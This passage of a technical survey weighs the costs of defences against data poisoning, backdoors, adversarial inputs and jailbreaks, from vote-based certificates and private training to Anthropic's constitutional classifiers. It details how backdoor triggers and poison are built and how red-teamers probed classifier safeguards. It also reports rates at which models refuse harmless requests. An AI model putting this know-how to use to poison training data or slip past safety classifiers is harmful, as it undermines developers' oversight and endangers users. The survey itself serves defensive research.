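After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty almost defeats the attack, which succeeds 6.63% of the time. Some of those successes must be ordinary mistakes, because a ten-class model that misclassifies a quarter of its images will put about 3% of all images in any given wrong class. Moving from the middle penalty to the strongest lowers clean accuracy by 4.0 points and attack success by 65, which looks like a good trade. But standard networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10, so if that is the dataset, the total loss of accuracy is roughly 20 points, compared with the average of 12 that Bunzel found for adversarially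 trained models.

Granziol concludes that longer training improves the frontier, and recommends combining it with the penalty to get models that are both highly accurate and robust to poisoning. With the strongest penalty, training for 450 epochs instead of 90 raises clean accuracy by 3.9 points (the paper's text says about 2%), but it also raises attack success from 6.63% to 70.68%. The middle penalty gives nearly the same result after only 90 epochs, with 79.18% clean accuracy and 71.96% attack success. The differences of 0.1 points in accuracy and 1.3 points in attack success are too small to mean much without repeated runs. Here longer training moved the model along the frontier, much as a weaker penalty would have done.

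Another pair of results gives the claim some support. Training for 450 epochs with the middle penalty gives almost the same attack success rate as training for 90 epochs with the weakest (81.99% and 82.10%), but clean accuracy is a modest 1.4 points higher. The attack success rate is at least 70% in every 450-epoch run in the table, so these runs give no evidence that long training can produce a model that is both accurate and resistant. An even stronger penalty might achieve this, but the table doesn't include one.

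The results also suggest that the strongest penalty mostly delayed the backdoor. Training five times as long brought the attack back, which should not have happened if the penalty had removed the network's capacity to learn the trigger. A designer relying on this defence would have to stop training before the network learns the trigger, but clean accuracy does not show when that happens, because it was higher after the longer run.

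## Defences with guarantees against poisoning, and their price

A certificate, unlike Granziol's gradient penalty, comes with a proof of how much poisoning a prediction can withstand. Researchers usually measure poisoning by the number of training examples that the attacker adds, removes or relabels.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a proof by confining each training example to one model out of many:

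1. Divide the training set into k parts that don't overlap.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run all k models on a new input and return the answer with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by the number of parts and use the remainder as the part number. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels add up to 12,345 goes into part 45. If they dealt the images out in order, an attacker who inserted one image at the front would move every later image into a different part. They also sort each part and fix the random seed before training, so that a model can change only if its part does.

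The certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose 50 models classify a picture, and 32 answer "cat", 10 answer "dog" and 8 give other answers. Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead of 22 by two. After 11 such changes, the vote is 21 to 21. If "cat" comes before "dog" in the list, it still wins, and the certificate covers 11 changes. If "dog" comes first, it wins the tie, and the certificate covers only 10. In general,

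certified changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not.

Altering an example counts as two changes, because the attacker in effect removes the original and inserts a new version, which may land in another part. A certificate for 11 changes therefore covers five altered examples. The proof does not depend on what the poison looks like or how the models learn.

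### The price of more parts

A vote among k models can never certify more than k/2 changes, so certifying many changes requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. The median in the table is the largest number of changes at which about half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

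| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

A model trained on only 20 digits is wrong half the time, but a vote among 3,000 such models is right 93% of the time because their mistakes are spread over many classes. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training set into 250 parts instead of 50 lowers both the accuracy and the median certificate, since the weaker models rarely agree by a wide margin. However, using more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which the median doesn't reflect. An easy image can be certified against up to 125 changes with 250 parts,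 but against at most 25 with 50 parts.

Even with 50 parts, clean accuracy is about 25 points below the 95% that standard networks reach, and the guarantee typically covers only nine changes to a training set of 50,000 images. Part of the accuracy gap is due to the older type of network that Levine and Feizi used. Total training time rises from about 75 minutes for 50 parts to five hours for 1,000, and every prediction requires running all the models.

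If Wang and colleagues are right about the lethal dose, only a learner that needs fewer examples could achieve a much better trade-off.

Such a learner is available if the attacker can change labels but not images. Levine and Feizi first trained a network on all CIFAR-10 images without labels, to pick out useful visual features. Each of the k models then used these features and learned only from the labels in its own part.

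| Parts | Clean accuracy | Median certified label flips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

Here, using 20 times as many parts lowers accuracy by only 1.9 points and protects against almost 16 times as many flips. The medians for 50 and 250 parts are about as high as a vote of that size can certify, which implies that the models nearly always agree. The certificates would therefore be no larger even if the models were far more robust.

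### How much of the price came from the proof

A guarantee based only on counting votes assumes that one wrong label can change a model's answer, which is very pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) presents EnsembleCert, which instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip to move each model's vote to each other class. It then finds the fewest label flips that would change the ensemble's result.

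Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and the winner would also win a tie. An attacker must then change four votes to change the result. Counting votes alone assumes that one label flip can change a vote, so it gives a certificate for three flips. If each of the eight winning votes takes at least 40 flips to change, the attacker needs at least 160 flips, and the certificate covers 159.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues find numbers like 40 mostly by using models whose answer is a weighted sum of the training labels, with more weight on examples that resemble the new input. The attacker's best strategy is then to flip the most influential labels first. If six labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 to a two-class decision, the total is 16. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the flipped labels must add up to more than 8 to change the answer. The two largest add up to 9, so the attacker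 needs at least two flips.

On CIFAR-10, with a strong ridge penalty, the median certificate was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, so 10 models gave up to 26.5% more protection than 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The old proof, which counted votes, could never certify more than five flips with 10 parts. It therefore missed nearly all of these models' resistance and made a thousand parts seem necessary.

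This depends on the penalty. With a very weak penalty, the certified number of flips on CIFAR-10 rose almost in proportion to the number of parts, because a few flips can change a fragile model. The trend reversed somewhere between penalty strengths of 1 and 5. A designer who wants few parts therefore needs strongly regularised models, which may also be somewhat less accurate. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 flips is higher than the 219 reported by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, although Levine and Feizi used other models and took the median over all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only the correctly classified ones.

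EnsembleCert probably does more to reduce computation than to preserve accuracy. Against label flips, using 1,000 parts instead of 50 had reduced accuracy by only 1.9 points, so there was little to recover. Defending against attackers who can also insert or change images reduced accuracy by much more, about 25 points, but EnsembleCert doesn't yet cover those attackers.

Splitting the data may reduce resistance to label flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that single models trained on all the labels had higher certified accuracy than votes among models of the same kind, each trained on part of the data. On CIFAR-10, a single model kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while counting votes across 1,000 parts can certify resistance to at most 500 flips.

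These calculations describe a neural network exactly only if it is infinitely wide. The error shrinks as a real network gets wider, but doesn't disappear. For ordinary networks, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows the training step by step and computes a range for each weight that contains every value the permitted poison could produce. If every network within the final ranges gives the same answer, no such poison can change it. The ranges also include many networks that no attack could produce, and can include more of them with each update. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that a closely related method from the same group gives useless bounds after a few updates, especially when there are many classes. That method still improved on vote counting when they used it inside EnsembleCert, for small linear models and a few parts.

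### Clipping and noise

A designer can also train one model on all the data and limit how much any example can affect it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for this, meant to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A training method meets the standard if, for any two training sets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible results,

P(result from A is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from B is in S) + δ

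Here ε is the privacy budget, not the perturbation budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The smaller ε is, the less any one example can affect the result.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Compute separately how each example would change the weights.
3. Clip each of these changes, so that none is longer than a fixed limit.
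4. Add the clipped changes together, along with random noise in proportion to the limit.
5. Update the weights and repeat.

If nobody can tell from the finished model whether a particular record was in the training set, a planted record can't have changed the model much. Suppose training is differentially private with ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, and 10% of training runs on clean data produce a model that gets a certain email wrong. One planted example can multiply that probability by at most e^0.1, and R planted examples by at most e^(0.1R). With 16 planted examples, the probability is at most 49.5%, so most runs still give the right answer, but with 17 the limit rises to 54.7% and a correct majority is no longer guaranteed. To benefit from this guarantee, the designer has to train many models with fresh noise and return their most common answer.

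*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) gets stronger certificates from the same training by replacing the single pair of ε and δ with a curve that gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. Combining the curves for different sources of randomness makes it possible to certify against backdoors. The designer adds noise during training to resist the poison, and noise to the input to resist the trigger.

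Partition aggregation fits the same scheme. If the designer picks one of N models at random, R changes to the training set affect that model with probability at most R/N. If they don't affect it, the input noise only has to protect against the trigger.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a network pretrained on ImageNet. The certificates weakened with more training epochs. They were better than those from an earlier analysis of DP-SGD, whose proof wrongly assumed that r poisoned examples could shift the sum of the clipped gradients no further than one could.

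The guarantee holds only for small triggers. One MNIST experiment limits the trigger to an ℓ2 distance of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1, so a visible mark would be far outside the guarantee.

### What private training costs

Limiting the influence of each example makes it hard to learn anything that appears only once or twice. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured this by fine-tuning a 6-billion-weight language model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles on some of the same topics and used another language model to check its claims against the originals. The table gives the average share of claims that were correct.

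| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4.8 points on the AI articles. Private fine-tuning kept only 0.9 points of that gain at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. The loss was smaller on the science articles, whose subjects were probably already in the model's training data. In a further experiment, a privately trained model learned a fact only when it was repeated several times, and under stricter privacy budgets the model didn't learn it even at the highest frequency tested. Feldman's argument predicts this loss.

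When the privately trained models had failed to learn something, they wrote false statements rather than leaving it out. Perplexity did not reveal these errors, and was often lower for the private models than for the ordinary one.

A language model loses more performance when it is trained privately from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights and a privacy budget of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The paper compares it with two models trained without privacy, the newer Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

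| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. Private training may not explain all of VaultGemma's performance gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and recipe of the previous generation. In return, VaultGemma showed no memorised passages when they tested it on about a million samples of its training text, while every other Gemma model had memorised some.

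Training VaultGemma also took a lot of computation. The noise added to each update stays the same size however many examples the update uses, so larger batches reduce its relative effect. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences per update and 100,000 updates, or about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The rule of 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues followed would give 20 billion tokens for a model of its size. Developers often train small models on far more tokens than that rule suggests, so privacy doesn't account for the whole difference.

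VaultGemma's formal guarantee gives very little protection against poisoning. With ε = 2, one planted sequence could raise the probability of a bad outcome from 1% to as much as 7.4%, and two could raise it to 55%. With three or more, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit on what an attack such as a backdoor planted with 250 documents could do. Clipping may well weaken such an attack far more than the formula can prove, but Sinha and colleagues tested memorisation, not poisoning.

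### What a certificate leaves out

Every certificate depends on a limit on the size of the attack, which the designer can't check. If an attacker has planted thousands of examples and won all 50 votes, the result is unanimous and the designer gets the largest certificate possible. That certificate is still true, because it guarantees only that a few more or fewer changes would have made no difference, and doesn't cover larger attacks.

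A certificate also doesn't show that an answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake with or without poison. It covers only the data used in the training stage that the proof addresses. The label-flip certificates on CIFAR-10 assume that the images the features came from are unpoisoned, and the backdoor certificates assume the same of ImageNet. Sinha and colleagues likewise point out that private fine-tuning leaves everything the model learned earlier unprotected.

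Certificates for language models have only begun to appear. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adapts partition aggregation to generated text and presents the first guarantees for an agent's tool calls, instruction following and training on human preferences. Private training has reached a larger scale. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports fine-tuning models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. The model it reports pre-training privately, VaultGemma, is tiny by current standards.

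Applying partition aggregation to pre-training would require a great deal of compute. A vote among k models can certify at most k/2 changes, so a guarantee against 250 planted documents would require at least 500 language models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text, and all of them would have to run for every answer.

A much smaller number of models might be enough in practice. Souly and colleagues found a threshold of 100 to 250 poisoned documents. If that threshold holds for each part of the data separately, an attacker facing 50 models would need that many documents to change each vote and around 25 votes to win, or roughly 2,500 to 6,250 documents in all. Counting votes would certify robustness against at most 25 documents. Proving a guarantee in the thousands would require showing how much poison each language model can absorb before its vote changes, as EnsembleCert does for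 very wide networks.

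## Whether a defence against one attack weakens resistance to another

A designer who needs protection against both altered inputs and planted training examples can't assume two defences will work together. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that adversarial training made image networks easier to backdoor. This was unexpected, since a network trained to ignore small changes might also ignore triggers. Granziol's gradient penalty, which is closely related to adversarial training, however, made a backdoor harder to plant.

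### Networks that rely more on the trigger

Weng and colleagues trained two networks on the same poisoned images, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. The poisoned images all came from the attacker's target class, so their labels were correct, and the only change was a small patch in one corner. After training, they put the patch on test images and counted how often each network misclassified them as the target class.

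| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The robust accuracies are probably too high, because they come from attacks of only five to ten steps. Weng and colleagues also assumed an unusually powerful attacker, who poisoned 5% of the training set. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, pointed out that this is half of the target class on CIFAR-10. But the effect was just as clear with 1% poisoned, where adversarial training raised backdoor success on CIFAR-10 from 15.2% to 88.9%. Even with a single-pixel patch, at the original 5%, success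 rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

Training for certified robustness can also make a network more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. Weng and colleagues tested interval bound propagation, which trains a network so that its answers can be proved stable within the perturbation budget. With 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, this training raised the backdoor's success rate from 81.8% to 100%.

Their explanation is that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. A standard network can classify a poisoned picture using many features, including fragile ones, so it has little need of the patch. Adversarial training makes the fragile features useless, but the patch remains useful because it changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255 and the inner search can't hide it. The patch also appears in only one class, so it always predicts the label correctly. In the task that Tsipras and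 colleagues invented, this would be like adding a second, perfectly reliable feature just as the network has to stop using the weak ones.

The direct evidence for this is thin. Weng and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected each network's answer and found that the adversarially trained one relied more on shapes people would recognise, but a reviewer objected that they showed this for only one image. One of their results also fits poorly, because adding layers that filter noise inside the network, without adversarial training, raised backdoor success on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6% while robust accuracy stayed at zero.

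The NeurIPS meta-review recommended the narrower claim that robust models more readily learn triggers that agree with the correct label. One reviewer asked what would happen with wrong labels, which the paper had not tested under adversarial training.

### When adversarial training removes the backdoor

Manoj and Blum ran an experiment of that kind on MNIST. They drew an X in the corner of some digits, changed their labels to the attacker's target, and trained a small network for two epochs. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3, the same limit used in adversarial training. These are the results when the target was the digit 0.

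| Poisoned share | Training error, standard | Training error, adversarial | Backdoor success, standard | Backdoor success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 1% | 17% | 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 22% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 1% | 33% | 100% | 5% |

After adversarial training, the backdoor succeeded at most 6% of the time for each of the ten target digits. When the network trains on a genuine 3, the inner search may add the trigger X, and the network must still answer "3", but a poisoned 3 with the same X has the label "0". The network can't follow both rules, and the genuine images outnumber the poisoned ones. Adversarial training therefore leaves no spare memorisation capacity for a trigger within the perturbation budget.

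The training error reveals the poisoning because it exceeds the 2% seen on clean data by almost exactly the poisoned share, so the network must be getting nearly all the poisoned examples wrong. Manoj and Blum proved a more general result: adversarial training either produces a model that resists the backdoor or fails visibly enough for the designer to reject the data. The proof assumes that the designer has enough data, knows which changes the attacker might use as a trigger, and can find the model with the lowest robust risk, which nobody can do exactly for a deep network.

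The warning may not be reliable in practice. Accidental labelling mistakes could also raise the training error. Two epochs is also very short, and a network trained for longer might memorise the poisoned digits one by one, which would lower the training error even if the network never learned the X as a general rule. The adversarially trained MNIST network that Sanyal and colleagues studied eventually fitted most of its wrong labels.

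### Which difference matters

In Manoj and Blum's experiment, unlike that of Weng and colleagues, the poisoned labels were wrong and the trigger was within the training budget. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, report results that help separate the effects of these two differences. They tried several triggers on CIFAR-10, including one that blends a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. The table compares three experiments in which 5% of the training set was poisoned.

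| Experiment | Trigger | Poisoned labels | Training budget | Backdoor success, standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Small patch | Correct | 8/255 | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Faint picture over the whole image | Wrong | 4/255 | 98.5% → 4.6% |
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | X of limited strength | Wrong | 0.3 | 100% → at most 1% |

Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues also tested patches with wrong labels, and ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training failed to stop them. Whether the inner search can imitate or cancel the trigger seems to matter more. The search can be effective against a faint pattern spread over the image, but it has very little effect on a few pixels that change completely.

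Spatial adversarial training can defend against patch triggers. It searches for the most harmful small shifts in pixel position, rather than changes in colour, and these shifts distort the patch. This cut the success of a patch trigger from 100% to 3.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Random distortions that reduced accuracy about as much left the attack succeeding 45% of the time, so much of the protection came from searching for the worst distortion. Spatial training was less effective against the faint picture, reducing its success only to about 80%.

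Nearly all of these findings can be true together, because adversarial training makes a network ignore the changes that the training's inner search can produce, and can make it depend more on everything else. The findings conflict only at large budgets. Gao and colleagues found that the success rate of a correctly labelled patch rose with the ℓ∞ budget, reaching 100% at 12/255, but fell close to zero at 16/255. Weng and colleagues, whom they criticised for ignoring the effect of the budget, had tried 16/255 on CIFAR-10 in their supplementary tests, and the backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time. Weng and colleagues had poisoned half of the target class and Gao and colleagues only a twentieth, which may account for the difference, though the networks also differed. Few designers would want the larger budget anyway, since clean accuracy was about 70% in one study and 62.8% in the other.

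Patches can be a problem even when nobody has poisoned the data. Guanhong Tao, Zhenting Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models trained on clean data and found 315 working backdoor triggers. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an ImageNet network give the attacker's chosen class for 93.8% of the validation images. They cite earlier findings that resistance to adversarial examples does little to remove such weaknesses, as one would expect if the patches far exceed the usual limits on adversarial perturbations.

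### Poison that lowers accuracy

Adversarial training is more dependable against poison that makes small changes to the training images in order to ruin clean accuracy. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, gave a simple reason. If the attacker moved each image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the poisoned version. A model that is right about everything within ε of the poisoned image is therefore right about the original too. In symbols,

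clean risk on the original data ≤ robust risk on the poisoned data

They altered CIFAR-10 training images within a budget of 8/255, kept the correct labels, and measured accuracy on clean test images.

| Change to the training images | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Each made to resemble another class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
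| Each made to resemble its own class more strongly | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| Same random pattern added to every image in a class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

The random patterns reduce a standard network to guessing, because it learns the pattern instead of the picture and test images don't have the pattern. Adversarial training recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to the poison, but it lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points if there was no poison. The defence is therefore worth using only if the designer thinks an attack on this scale is reasonably likely.

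### Poison that undermines adversarial training

The bound above applies to clean accuracy, not robust accuracy. Paleka and Sanyal proved that wrong labels can raise robust error, but an attacker can also raise it while keeping the labels correct. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* by making the fragile features in the training images look stronger than they are.

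In the illustrative figures from Tsipras and colleagues' task, each weak feature is centred at 0.03 in the direction of the true label, and the attacker's budget is 0.06.

1. The poisoner moves each weak feature of the training data further towards the true label, to 0.09.
2. During adversarial training, the inner search pulls it back by 0.06, to 0.03. The feature still points the right way, so the model learns to rely on it.
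3. In use, the real feature is at 0.03 again. An attacker moves it by 0.06, to −0.03, and it now points to the wrong label.

Training with a budget of 0.09 would have neutralised the poisoned feature. A training budget of twice the attacker's is always enough, because the altered test image and the image the poisoner would have made from the same original are each within ε of that original. Tao and colleagues tested both the attack and the remedy on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

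| Training images | Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The poison raised clean accuracy by almost six points, so a designer who looked only at that measure would think training had gone unusually well. The larger budget restored robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was about two points lower than with normal adversarial training on clean data.

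The poisoning attack needs control of most of the dataset. When 80% of the images were clean, robust accuracy under a weaker, 20-step attack was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% without poison. The poisoning attack is therefore a greater danger to someone who downloads a complete dataset from an untrusted source than to someone who collects images from many places. A designer who raises the ℓ∞ budget to resist this kind of poison may also make another kind more effective. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, raising the budget from 8/255 towards 12/255 strengthened the patch backdoor.

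### Defending against both at once

Some defences that target only backdoors reduce clean accuracy very little. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reduced backdoor success on a CIFAR-10 network from 88.9% to 0.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Correctly labelled poison can be harder to remove. *SAGE* (2026), which cleans the training data using a set of verified examples, lost at most 2.4 points of clean accuracy on four such attacks, but the attacks still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time. A rival method suppressed three of the four attacks better, but its clean accuracy was only 46% to 55%. These figures don't measure robust accuracy, and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) likewise scores defences only on clean accuracy and backdoor success.

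A standard poison filter may not work when combined with adversarial training. Weng and colleagues tried two filters that look for unusual activity inside the network. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 50%, 10% or 5% of the target class, and in each case about the same percentage of the images that the filters removed were poisoned, so the filters did no better than removing images from that class at random. On ImageNet, one filter cut backdoor success from 65.4% to 11.9%, but it discarded so many good images that the network recognised only 8% of genuine test images in the target class, down from 38%.

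Weng and colleagues had more success with neural cleansing, which reconstructs the likely trigger from the finished network and then retrains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of a complicated trigger from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in a standard one. They recommend combining neural cleansing with adversarial training. However, the poisoned images had correct labels in the adversarially trained case and wrong labels in the standard one, so the difference may not be due to adversarial training. The paper also doesn't report the clean or robust accuracy of the repaired networks, so the repair may have reduced either.

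Gao and colleagues combined ℓ∞ and spatial adversarial training, so that the search could disrupt both faint patterns and patches. Averaged over seven attacks, the results were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended → combined | Backdoor success, undefended → combined |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% → 81.6% | 97.2% → 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.9% → 56.2% | 97.9% → 5.5% |

The combined method lowers clean accuracy by 12.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.7 on CIFAR-100. Most of the loss probably comes from the spatial part, which had lowered accuracy by over ten points on its own. Private training did far worse in the same comparison on CIFAR-10, with 70.7% clean accuracy and 75.5% backdoor success. Gao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against adversarial training, and it failed. This failure is weak evidence of safety, because the attack never succeeded more than 49% of the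 time even against standard training. They did not measure robust accuracy, and their ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual one, so the combined method may offer little protection against ordinary adversarial examples.

A less demanding approach uses a connection between the two attacks. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, searched for any small change that would make a backdoored network misclassify an image, and found that the network usually classified the changed image as the backdoor's target class. These adversarial examples also resembled images with the trigger in the network's internal features. Training on them with their correct labels therefore works much like training on correctly labelled images with the trigger, even though the designer doesn't know the trigger. Their method alternates between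 this training and removing suspicious images. As the backdoor fades, the training becomes ordinary adversarial training.

Niu and colleagues' method cut the success rate of five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 99% or more to below 1.5%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.6 points there, and by 1.1 to 4.9 points on ten ImageNet classes. They write that the method also competes with the best defences against adversarial examples. But its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92% to 94%, whereas Tao and colleagues' ResNet-18, a similar network, had 82% after adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255. A defence that loses so little accuracy may not also resist perturbations of that size.

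## The price of resisting adversarial inputs in language models and agents

An attacker can change every colour value in a photograph of a cat by up to 8/255 of its range, and it will still look like a cat. Text has no equivalent limit, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that this is a problem for adversarial training, which needs a known set of changes that don't affect the right answer. A developer can judge whether a particular rewording is a forbidden request, but can't search all possible rewordings in advance.

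In a jailbreak, someone gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. An agent, which uses tools such as email or a web browser, can also fail through prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions that someone has planted in a message or web page. Clean accuracy measures few of the drawbacks of preventing these failures, so developers also track refusals of harmless requests, extra computation and unfinished tasks.

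### Refused requests and the cost of screening

One defence leaves the language model alone and puts classifiers around it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built such a system:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, but helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not.
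2. Have a language model write requests and answers of both kinds, and vary them by translating and rewording.
3. Train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second gives a new score after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The first version of the classifiers was designed for robustness above all else. Anthropic invited 405 people to find a single method that would get ten forbidden questions answered, and offered up to $15,000 for one. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. But the classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product.

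For the second version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. This version cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested, and compute rose by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry, so chemistry students would get more of the extra refusals than most users. When the constitution also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

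Most of that computation goes on conversations that are obviously harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced it by starting with a check that adds very little computation. Their probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. Many false alarms from the probe are tolerable because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic, about 550 of every 10,000 conversations went to the second check, and the system would have refused five.

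| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

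Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the probe. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. The reduction in computation is much clearer. If the older design still adds 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to the estimate of roughly 1% that *Exstill* (2026) attributes to Anthropic. Testers found too few weaknesses to rank the last three systems. At the third system's rate, they would expect to find fewer than two in 198,000 queries.

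OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide which conversations a slower reasoning model should examine, according to *Exstill*. The slower model sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, but a harmful answer may then reach the user before the check finishes.

For any one classifier, a stricter threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found no such pattern across 21 language models. They refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts, and this rate was almost unrelated to the share of harmful prompts they answered (a correlation of −0.03). Many of these models could therefore do better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

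### Buying robustness with reasoning time

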